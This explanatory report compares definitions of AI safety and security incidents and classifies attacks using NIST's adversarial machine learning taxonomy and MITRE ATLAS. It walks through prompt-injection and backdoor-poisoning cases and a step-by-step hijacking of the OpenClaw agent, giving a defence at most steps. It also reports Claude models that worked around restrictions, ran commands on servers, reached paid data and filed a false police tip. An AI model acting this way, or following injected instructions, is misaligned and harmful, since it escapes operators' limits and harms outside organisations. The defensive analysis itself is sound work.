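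The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or some information is the target. A single event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's computers without being instructed to. But many control incidents would not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that make payments or move physical machinery without authorisation.

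A stranger might send the office assistant an email with hidden instructions that cause it to email a confidential contract to someone outside the company. The agencies count an action caused by a prompt injection like this as instructed, because an adversarial source directed it. They also count an action caused by a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed. The company has therefore had a cybersecurity incident in which the attacker used its assistant as a tool.

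Now suppose there was no stranger. An employee asked the assistant to settle a customer's question. The company had told the assistant never to send contracts outside, but it attached the contract because that was the quickest way to settle the question. The message, attachment and recipient are the same as before. This time it is a control incident if the action counts as significant. It is probably also a cybersecurity incident, since a secret has left the company, although no attacker caused it.

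The outgoing mail log would look the same in both cases, so an investigator has to find out what the assistant read before it acted. After an injection, the company should look for the attacker and for other mailboxes the attacker has written to. After a control incident, the cause is more likely to be the model or how the company set it up, and other copies may do the same thing. Singhal compares this to what reliability engineers call common-mode failure. Every copy of a model shares its defects, so a flaw affects everyone who uses the model at once, unless a later safeguard catches it.

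Some cases fit the definition awkwardly. An honest supplier might write, "Please send the contract to my colleague as well," and the assistant might obey although its rules forbid it. The action is literally uninstructed, because the supplier is not an adversary and the operator did not ask for it, yet a sentence in an email caused it. The same problem arises when an employee innocently asks for something the rules prohibit, unless the employee counts as the operator. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, where the people who set the task usually also set the limits. In an office, many more people can tell the assistant what to do.

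The older American definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies quote for comparison, covers violations of security policies and acceptable-use policies as well as threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability. On a plain reading, it would include a harmless jailbreak that breaks a chatbot provider's terms of use, and also the phishing email if those terms prohibit fraud.

Singhal objects to the idea of a model that "goes rogue", because an action is rogue only relative to a policy that people have written, and another company's policy might permit it. A model also does nothing until someone prompts it, deploys it or connects it to tools, and accounts of what went wrong tend to leave those people out. For instance, a Californian law requires developers to treat certain deception by a model against its own developer as a critical safety incident. It exempts tests designed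 to bring out the deception, but its definition does not mention anyone else who prompted or configured the model. The federal agencies' definition is better because it depends on who directed the action, but it still leaves out much of what the operator did to make the action likely.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. It left the name and contact fields empty and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026).

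According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorted the company's cases into four groups. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when the model cannot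 complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can do little to check that judgment. The Philadelphia police took the matter more seriously, pointing out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. They said technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

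No attacker was involved in the false tip, so it is a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' definitions. It is less clearly a control incident. Anthropic didn't ask for a false witness statement, but it did ask the model to invent tasks and perform them on live pages, and filling in a form is an obvious task for a page that has one. Anthropic says the model should not have submitted such forms, and the agencies' definition includes implicit limits, so the case probably fits. Whether it was "significant" is debatable, because a tip that ends up as spam looks like a near-miss, but a murder victim's family might consider it significant.

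Among Anthropic's other groups, running commands on someone else's server is a cybersecurity incident for the server's owner, whether a person or a model did it. Working around a limit on the model's own tool may affect nobody outside Anthropic. Like the harmless jailbreak, it means that a barrier people relied on has failed, though no one has been hurt yet.

Earlier incidents that summer were more serious, and it is even harder to say who instructed what. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the test environment connected. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The operator had asked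 for this kind of action, but not against these targets.

Human error put the models on the real internet, but when Anthropic later examined the incidents, it also found two recurring problems in the model. One was "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. These are Anthropic's findings about its own product, but it has also signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation.

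### Schemes that cover both

Several companies have tried to cover safety and security in one document so that product reviewers don't have to settle the definitions first. In 2019 Siva Kumar and colleagues divided machine learning failures into intentional and unintentional ones, to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. Intentional failures, such as poisoning or model theft, are caused by an active adversary. In unintentional failures, the system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. One example is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated goal in a way its designers never wanted.

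This is essentially the distinction Lin and colleagues drew six years later, and it has the same trouble with the phishing customer. It also assumes that only people have intentions worth recording. That was reasonable when the typical system sorted images, but it does not make clear how to classify an agent that works around a restriction to finish a task.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses, published a *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in 2025. It sorts failures by their effects. A security failure causes a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a safety failure harms users or society at large. The taxonomy also separates failures that are new with agents from known failures of other AI systems that may become worse in agents.

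A company that sorts incidents by effect can classify them without first identifying an attacker. The office assistant's stray contract is a loss of confidentiality whether or not a stranger asked for it. The drawback is that an incident's cause and effect can fall into different categories. Microsoft, for example, lists an agent's misinterpretation of instructions under safety, but an agent that misunderstands an instruction could easily send a secret to the wrong person.

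Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, went beyond two categories in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work. They divide the risks into four areas:

- Misuse: a user instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
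- Misalignment: the AI system takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the AI system causes harm without realising it. An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

Shah and colleagues clearly classify the phishing customer's case as misuse, whether or not a guardrail failed. Under misalignment, they treat the AI system itself as a possible adversary, which applies security thinking to a problem that has no human attacker. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment, but warn that their risk areas do not cover everything and can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might get a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

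The line between misalignment and a mistake depends on what the AI system knew, which is often hard to establish. The false tip to the police was misalignment if Claude Haiku 4.5 had some idea that Anthropic would not want it sent, and a mistake if the model thought the page was a practice exercise. The "biased reasoning" in the earlier incidents falls in between, because the models had evidence that the internet was real and tended to explain it away. Ordinary false statements by a chatbot would count as mistakes, although some lists of security risks include misinformation. Prompt injection is harder to classify than any of these cases, because the stranger who writes the email is a "user" only in a loose sense.

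The table applies the definitions to the cases. An "if" means the answer depends on a fact or an interpretation that the definition leaves open.

| Case | Lin and colleagues: is the harm intended? | Qi and colleagues: what needs protection? | Singhal: whose standard applies? | NIST, NSA and CISA: what kind of incident? | Google DeepMind: which area? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with a useless answer | Security | Security | Security | Cybersecurity, if it breaks the terms of use | Misuse, if the user wanted to do harm |
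| Phishing email, no guardrail broken | Probably security | Safety | Safety | Cybersecurity, if it breaks the terms of use | Misuse |
| Salesman takes the customer list | Security | Unclear, since he is not an outsider | Security, if company policy forbids it | Cybersecurity | Misuse |
| Curious user makes a chatbot insult people | Both | Safety, and security if play counts as malicious | Security | Cybersecurity, if it breaks the terms of use | Unclear, since the user wants no harm |
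| Assistant sends a contract because of an injected instruction | Security | Security | Security | Cybersecurity | Misuse, if the stranger counts as a user |
| Assistant sends the same contract with no such instruction | Safety | Safety | Security | Control, and probably cybersecurity too | Misalignment or mistake |
| False tip to the police | Safety | Safety | Security, if a policy ruled it out | Control, or a near-miss | Misalignment or mistake |

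## Classifying attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge

To stop an attack, a company needs to know what kind of attack it is. A stranger who emails the office assistant and a supplier who tampers with its model may both obtain the same contract, but stopping them takes different defences. In a taxonomy NIST published in March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on learned models by five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control, and what the attacker knows.

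### Type of system and stage of life

A predictive system, such as a spam filter, assigns a label or a number to its input. A generative system produces new content, such as text or images. An attacker can only change which of two answers a spam filter gives. A language model can write almost anything, and it may also read documents and operate tools, so an attacker has more to gain from attacking it.

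Attacks happen at two main stages, training and deployment. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion and prompt injection happen once the model is in use. Training a generative model takes several steps, and attackers may be able to reach more than one. Some publishers of training data distribute a list of web addresses instead of the data itself. An attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what later developers download. Publishers can counter this by providing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file that developers can use to check whether the file has changed. Later training steps rely on people who write or rate examples, some of whom may be dishonest.

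Some attacks span both training and deployment. To use a backdoor in a predictive model, an attacker plants it during training, then triggers it after deployment with an input containing a particular pattern.

### The attacker's goal

For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list three goals, one for each of the classic security properties:

- Availability breakdown: the attacker stops other people from getting timely and reliable service, for example by poisoning a model until it is useless or by sending inputs that take unusually long to process.
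- Integrity violation: the attacker makes the system produce the output the attacker wants.
- Privacy compromise, the field's name for a loss of confidentiality: the attacker learns something about the model or its training data. In membership inference, for instance, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model on its patients, that may be enough to identify someone as a patient.

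"Goal" here means the security property the attacker violates, regardless of motive. A blackmailer and a bored student who extract the same medical records fall into the same category, so the classification does not help a hospital estimate how likely either is to try.

Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal for generative systems, which they call misuse enablement. The attacker gets around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use, such as refusals to give answers that could help someone hurt others. A program that reads road signs has few abilities worth restricting, but a large language model picks up many from its training data, including some that its developer does not want to offer every customer.

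A jailbreak could also count as an integrity violation, as Qi and colleagues argue. A separate category is still useful because any victim of a jailbreak is likely to be someone who has never used the system, whereas other integrity violations often harm its users.

### What the misuse goal does to the line between safety and security

Adding misuse to a security taxonomy brings in part of AI safety, but only where the owner has put up a technical barrier. The definition of misuse does not depend on how harmful the output is. Vassilev and colleagues do not specify which uses an owner might forbid, because the same techniques often work against very different restrictions.

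Under this definition, the customer who gets a chatbot to write a phishing email has not attacked the system if the chatbot has no guardrail against it. If the provider then adds a filter and the customer disguises the next request to get past it, that request is an attack, even though the purpose and the victim are the same. Violating only a ban in the terms of service would not count as an attack, because the definition requires a technical restriction.

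A provider with no guardrails therefore cannot suffer a misuse attack, however much harm its customers do. A count of misuse attacks could make a careless provider look better than a careful one. Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial machine learning as neither a complete solution to safety nor a subset of it, and leave the exact relationship for further work.

### What the attacker can control

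The taxonomy lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems and four for attacks on generative ones, with three in common.

| Capability | Type of system | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Both | The attacker can insert or change some of the training examples |
| Model control | Both | The attacker can change the model's weights, for instance by training it further |
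| Query access | Both | The attacker can send inputs to the model and see its outputs |
| Testing data control | Predictive | The attacker can alter the inputs that the finished model has to classify |
| Source code control | Predictive | The attacker can change the training program or a software library it uses |
| Label limit | Predictive | The attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels |
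| Resource control | Generative | The attacker can change documents, web pages or other material that the model reads while running |

"Label limit" is a restriction on the attacker, who can add training examples but can't choose their labels. It applies, for example, when a security company collects suspicious files from the public to train a virus detector. Anyone can submit a file, but the company uses its own tools to determine whether to label it as a virus. Poisoning is still possible under this limit, though an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor typically needs more examples.

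Resource control matters most for the office assistant. An attacker gains it by sending an email, and the company cannot prevent this without cutting itself off from its customers. Training data control is easier to restrict, at least for data the company collects itself.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can only use it as a customer would. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

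Evasion shows why this knowledge helps. Let x be a picture of a stop sign, F(x) the label a model gives it, and t the label the attacker wants, such as "speed limit". The attacker looks for a change δ to the picture that solves this problem:

minimise the size of δ, subject to F(x + δ) = t

A white-box attacker can use the weights to calculate how each pixel affects the answer, then adjust all the pixels in the most useful direction. A black-box attacker has to send altered pictures and learn from the answers. This is slower, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

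Attackers can also train a substitute model, develop an attack on it using full knowledge of how it works, and try that attack on the real target. This often works because different models learn similar ways of telling things apart. Researchers have also used language models with public weights to develop jailbreaks that worked on models whose weights were secret. Keeping weights secret therefore gives limited protection against evasion and jailbreaks.

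Few real attackers have complete knowledge, but white-box tests are useful because they show how a system performs in the worst case. The tests should also cover attackers who know about the defence. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that did well against weak attacks, and others have then broken them with stronger ones.

### Two attacks classified

Suppose a company trains a model to read road signs, using photographs that volunteers upload and label. An attacker uploads pictures of stop signs with a small coloured square on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The model learns to connect the square with speed limits. It still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes the company's accuracy tests. When the attacker later sticks a square on a real stop sign, the model reads it as a speed limit sign. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first backdoor of this type in 2017.

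In the other case, a stranger emails the office assistant with hidden instructions to forward a confidential contract.

| Dimension | Poisoned sign reader | Email to the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive | Generative |
| Stage | Training to plant the backdoor, deployment to use it | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity violation | Privacy compromise |
| Capability | Training data control, including labels, and testing data control | Resource control |
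| Knowledge | Gray-box: the attacker knows some training data but not the weights | Black-box |
| Entry in the 2025 index | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) |

Small changes to the attacks would change their classification. If the first attacker mislabelled so many pictures that the sign reader became useless, the goal would be availability breakdown, and the company would probably notice the fall in accuracy. If the stranger's email made the assistant misreport a bank account number, the goal would be an integrity violation. This is why the index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy.

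The classification also helps people choose defences. The sign company should check the pictures and labels it receives from volunteers. The same checks on the office assistant's training data would not stop the stranger's attack, because the stranger never touched that data.

The email fits less well. "Privacy compromise" describes the loss of the contract, but not an outsider's use of the company's assistant to send it. If the assistant could also pay invoices, an outsider might get it to make a fraudulent payment without learning any secrets. That would probably count as an integrity violation, as would a misleading summary of an email, although the payment would do much more immediate damage. The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents, in which Vassilev and colleagues say security research on them is still in its early stages.

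### From the 2019 draft to an index of attacks on agents

NIST began this work with a draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), which organised the field into attacks, defences and consequences. Tabassi worked at NIST and the other four authors at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. NIST replaced the draft with a new one in March 2023 and published the final version in January 2024.

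For the 2025 edition, NIST restructured the part on generative AI and added the index, which gives each type of attack a number. In a presentation on the new edition, Vassilev said that the numbers let people refer to attacks precisely and make it easier to build products that check compliance. For example, a customer could ask a supplier for its test results on NISTAML.015 without first agreeing on a definition of indirect prompt injection.

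NIST's draft of 9 November 2026, Special Publication 2400-102, keeps the main dimensions and adds an index of attacks on agents alongside the general one. People who buy or test systems like the office assistant will be able to refer to a specific attack on an agent, which was hard with an index organised around models.

Comments on the draft close on 18 December 2026, and NIST may change the entries before it publishes the final version. Until then, any contract that cites an index number should also name the edition.

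### The limits of the defences

Vassilev and colleagues describe defences against most of the attacks they classify, and how those defences fail. Designers of encryption can often prove that a system is secure under stated conditions, but developers of widely used machine learning methods have no comparable proofs, so they mostly adopt defences because they seem to work.

The record on evasion is poor. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen defences. Three approaches have held up better:

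- Adversarial training adds altered examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. It usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and producing the examples is expensive.
- Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. It can guarantee the answer against changes up to a certain size, but only for some inputs, and it also tends to reduce accuracy.
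- Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check how a model behaves across a range of inputs. Researchers have had trouble extending it to large models.

Crude poisoning is often easy to spot because it makes the model worse at everything, but careful poisoning is much harder to detect. Cleaning the training data works better when an attacker has tampered with a lot of it, so attackers have a reason to change as little as they can. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. For example, if most pictures of cows include grass, a model may learn to connect grass with cows even though nobody planted the connection.

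Guardrails also have theoretical limits. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that makes a harmful answer rarer but still possible therefore leaves a way to get it. The result does not provide a method for finding the prompt or an estimate of how long the search will take. NIST (2026) added a mathematical proof in support of continuous monitoring and updating.

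Testing a system before release is still worthwhile because it can block the easier attacks and make the rest too much trouble for many attackers. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may need other measures when a model has dangerous abilities or when people trust it with important decisions. They advise designers to assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. They let each organisation decide how much risk to accept, and their taxonomy does not rank attacks by likelihood.

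### How realistic the attackers are

The real attacks in the taxonomy are often simpler than those in research papers. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the mathematical optimisation that researchers favour. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, some by people wearing masks or showing pictures of someone else. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get past the service in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

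In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who worked on AI systems to check whether attackers would have the access that researchers assume. They recruited 271 participants between April and July 2023, mainly through social media, professional contacts and online communities. The survey was anonymous and unpaid, with up to 43 questions, and 201 participants completed it. About half had models in production, and 77 percent worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America.

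In the most common arrangement, which 32.8 percent of participants reported, outsiders could send queries and see the results but could not access the training data or weights. Another 25.1 percent gave outsiders no access at all. Only 4.1 percent gave them the access needed for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6 percent for black-box evasion.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often "too generous with the attacker". Their evidence is strongest for poisoning. In 13 of the 16 papers they considered, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, and in the other three, more than 30 percent. Yet 71.6 percent of the participants in their study gave outsiders no access to their training data, and only 6.6 percent made it public.

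Some companies keep their training data closed but collected much of it from public sources, where an outsider could have tampered with it. If a company takes 30 percent of its data from the web, though, one attacker would control only a small part of that 30 percent. The survey's figures for public data therefore probably overstate how many companies are exposed to the attacks in these papers. Attacks that need only a small share of the data are a more realistic worry, and Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that such attacks can work on language models.

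The evidence on queries is less convincing. Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that attacks in published research required with the number that participants allowed:

| Number of queries | Evasion papers requiring it | Model-stealing papers requiring it | Participants allowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
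| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | – | 19.1% |

Most of the evasion attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few participants set a limit in that range. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. The rows add up to about 29 percent of participants allowing at least 100 queries and about 24 percent allowing at least 1,000. Making an attack work with 100 queries instead of 1,000 would therefore expose only a few more systems. Companies that allow unlimited queries could gain more by setting a low limit, but this would inconvenience some customers.

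White-box attacks may also be more realistic than the 4.1 percent suggests. Nearly half of the participants (48.1 percent) took someone else's model and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can study it closely without access to the company's version.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest for a company with an office assistant. Grosse and colleagues did not give the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products like ChatGPT, so it largely leaves out companies that simply rent a model. It measured outsiders' access to training data, queries, outputs and weights, but not to the emails and web pages a model reads. That access matters most for the assistant, and any stranger can get it by sending an email or publishing a web page.

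Other surveys have studied what practitioners know about attacks. The questionnaire for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) described each attack, and participants said how relevant it was to their work. One possible answer was "I don't understand threat scenario". *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews at 28 organisations in which most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems.

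In their own survey, Kakkad and colleagues found that people with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. They recruited only 12 participants, through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni network. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two measures of security background, and 0.056 and 0.101 for machine learning. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, one more participant could have changed the result, so the finding is plausible but the survey is too small to establish it.

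The newest study, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), also covers the system most like the office assistant. The researchers worked with a small or medium-sized company whose system reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports for them. Language models supported three of its ten processes. The researchers searched the literature for methods of finding threats to such a system, narrowed 337 papers to eight, and tried three of the methods.

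The methods identified different threats, so the company's list of risks would have depended partly on which one it chose. They also gave limited help with threats from software suppliers and with human-centred security problems. Seven of the company's developers rated the methods after reading a report on the results. Their ratings indicate whether the output seemed useful, but provide little evidence of whether a small team could have produced it without the researchers.

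A company can use NIST's taxonomy to fill part of the supplier gap, because its index has a separate category for supply chain attacks, including tampered models. The taxonomy is less useful for human problems, such as employees who act on the assistant's answers without checking them. Vassilev and colleagues discuss attackers who exploit that trust, but not ordinary inaccuracy, which can mislead employees without an attack.

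## Describing an attack as a series of steps

NIST's index lists the email that hijacks the office assistant under a single entry, indirect prompt injection, but the attack takes several steps. The stranger has to find an address that the assistant reads, write to it, get the assistant to follow the instructions, have it find the contract, and get a copy out of the company. The company could notice or stop the theft at most of these points. MITRE, the non-profit that worked with NIST on the 2019 draft, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue that breaks attacks on AI systems into steps like these.

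### Tactics and techniques

A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or avoiding detection. A technique is a way to achieve that aim. To get in, an attacker might corrupt a plug-in that the company installs, or put instructions on a web page that its AI agent will read. Each technique has a number, and some have sub-techniques. For example, MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* is AML.T0051, and its sub-techniques include direct and indirect injection.

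The catalogue takes the form of a matrix, with a column for each tactic and the techniques listed underneath. The columns run roughly from preparation to damage, but a real attack may skip some and return to others. In release 2026.07, MITRE (2026) defines 16 tactics:

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target's AI systems |
| Resource development | Make, buy or steal what the attack will need |
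| Initial access | Get a first foothold |
| AI model access | Reach the model, directly or through a product that uses it |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold after a restart or a password change |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Defense evasion | Avoid detection |
| Credential access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Find out what the surrounding system contains |
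| Lateral movement | Move from one part of the system to others |
| Collection | Gather the data worth stealing |
| AI attack staging | Prepare the attack on the model, for example by training a substitute |
| Command and control | Communicate with hijacked systems |
| Exfiltration | Get data out |
| Impact | Disrupt, alter or destroy systems and data |

Fourteen of these correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Only AI model access and AI attack staging are specific to AI. Model access includes access to the physical surroundings where a system collects its data, so someone who can put a sticker on a stop sign has a form of it. Attack staging is hard to prevent because attackers can do much of it on their own machines, where the defender can't see it.

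MITRE links case studies and mitigations to the techniques. A case study describes one incident or demonstration as a sequence of steps, each with its tactic and technique. MITRE (2023) defines a mitigation as a security concept or class of technology that can prevent an attack from succeeding. A company whose system resembles one in a case study can look up the techniques used and find the mitigations MITRE lists for each.

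### From the 2020 matrix to agents

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE and Microsoft modelled on ATT&CK. More organisations joined in 2021, including McAfee and Cardiff University, and the matrix got its present name. An operations manager at MITRE said it needed a stronger name to encourage people to adopt it. When the ATLAS website launched in June 2021, MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies.

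MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the catalogue as of September 2025. The September release added a group of techniques against AI agents, which MITRE had developed with the security company Zenity. One is context poisoning, in which an attacker plants something in an agent's memory or in a conversation to affect what the agent does later. Others involve changing an agent's settings or extracting data through the tools the agent already has. A month later, MITRE added lateral movement to the tactics. In its definition of the tactic, MITRE describes agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

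ATLAS has grown faster since then. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, Citigroup and Siemens, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over ten mitigations and over 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases. *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, which the security company Expel updated in August 2026 from MITRE's figures, gives totals of 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* advises citing a release number with any count because the totals change so often.

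### One attack from start to finish

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act across its user's computer systems without constant supervision. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a report on four attacks against it, each with its own ATLAS case study. In one case study, AML.CS0051, researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious web page could give an attacker lasting remote control of the agent.

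The table shows the attack tactic by tactic. The defences at the second, third and fourth steps come from MITRE's report, and watching network traffic is an ordinary security measure.

| Step | Tactic | How a defender might notice or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker prepares a web page containing hidden instructions | Resource development | No chance, since this happens outside the victim's systems |
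| The agent reads the page | Initial access | The visit looks normal, but the owner can restrict which tools the agent may use after reading untrusted material |
| The model mistakes the instructions for legitimate ones and runs a powerful tool | Execution | The user never asked for this tool, so the software can block the call |
| The attacker's script adds lasting instructions to the agent's future system prompts | Persistence | Logs can record the change, and the owner can protect the agent's memory against it |
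| The agent takes new commands from the attacker's server | Command and control | The network carries traffic to an unfamiliar address |

In NIST's terms, this attack is an indirect prompt injection during deployment, by an attacker with resource control. From this classification, the owner knows what kind of weakness to look for, and the obvious response is a better filter on what the agent reads. The table shows that if the filter fails, the owner still has three chances to stop the attack after the agent has read the page.

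Some steps are also more harmful to miss than others. If the attack reaches execution but the agent's standing instructions cannot change, the attacker may do damage once and then has to start again. After the persistence step, the agent carries the attacker's instructions, so blocking the web page no longer helps and the owner has to find and remove them.

Suppose an attack has to get past four defences, each of which stops it half the time, independently of the others. The attacker succeeds in one attempt in 16 on average (½ × ½ × ½ × ½), compared with one in two against a single defence. But someone who can try 20 times unnoticed still has about a 72 percent chance of getting through at least once. The defences therefore need to alert the owner as well as block attacks, so that the owner can shut the attacker out after the first few failures. Real defences are also seldom independent.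 If two of them rely on the same model to recognise a malicious instruction, wording that gets past one will probably get past the other.

MITRE compared the sequences of all four attacks. In the other three, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet, others poisoned an add-on in a public registry, and another took over the host computer through a single click on a link. The attacks began differently, but the same few techniques recurred: prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques". A defence at a chokepoint works against several attacks, including some that begin in ways nobody has thought of yet. However, a known chokepoint may still lack a defence. MITRE's report lists the mitigation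 for changes to an agent's configuration as "Still Under Investigation".

### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

ATLAS and ATT&CK used to cover fairly distinct kinds of attack. ATT&CK describes how attackers break into computers, networks and accounts. CyberDefenders point out that it had nothing on poisoning a training set or extracting a model, which ATLAS covers. If an attacker has a chatbot write malware and then uses the malware against a hospital, the attack belongs in ATT&CK, because the target is the hospital's network and the chatbot is only a tool. In Megas and colleagues' terms, ATLAS is mainly for "secure" and ATT&CK can help with "thwart".

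During 2026 MITRE also brought AI into ATT&CK. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* lists new attack techniques that involve using AI, such as querying public AI services to plan an attack. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE's research partnership with industry, also includes articles on "invisible prompt injection", an attack on a model, among its sources for version 19. Version 20 followed on 13 October. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes the additions in that version as "AI-focused and AI-enabled" and mentions an account of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

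Prompt injection is hard to classify as either an attack on an AI system or an attack that uses one. When a stranger uses an email to take over the office assistant, the assistant is first the victim and then the tool that searches the files and sends out the contract. From then on, the attack looks like an ordinary break-in through a hijacked account. A security team that watches only for ATT&CK's traditional techniques might see the search and the outgoing message without understanding how they began. ATT&CK is also the older and much larger catalogue, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company systems alone, and more security teams already work with it. Adding AI techniques to it makes the division less tidy, but probably means that more defenders will see those techniques.

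### ATT&CK and 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has tested how well ATT&CK describes attackers who use AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics in that version.

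Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement (working through a network after breaking in). The figures cover only what people asked Claude to do, and many users may have moved through networks by other means that Anthropic could not see.

Every observation fitted a category in ATT&CK, but this is limited support for the catalogue. From the larger number of accounts that the company banned, Guru and colleagues had chosen ones with enough detail to map, so a good fit was likely from the start. The categories also failed to make some distinctions, which is the more interesting result.

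To compare the accounts, Guru and colleagues gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. A traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. An inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program has no harmful intent, so this formula would put the risk at zero even though the program exists. Guru and colleagues instead add scores for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact, so such a case still scores above zero. The total measures how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

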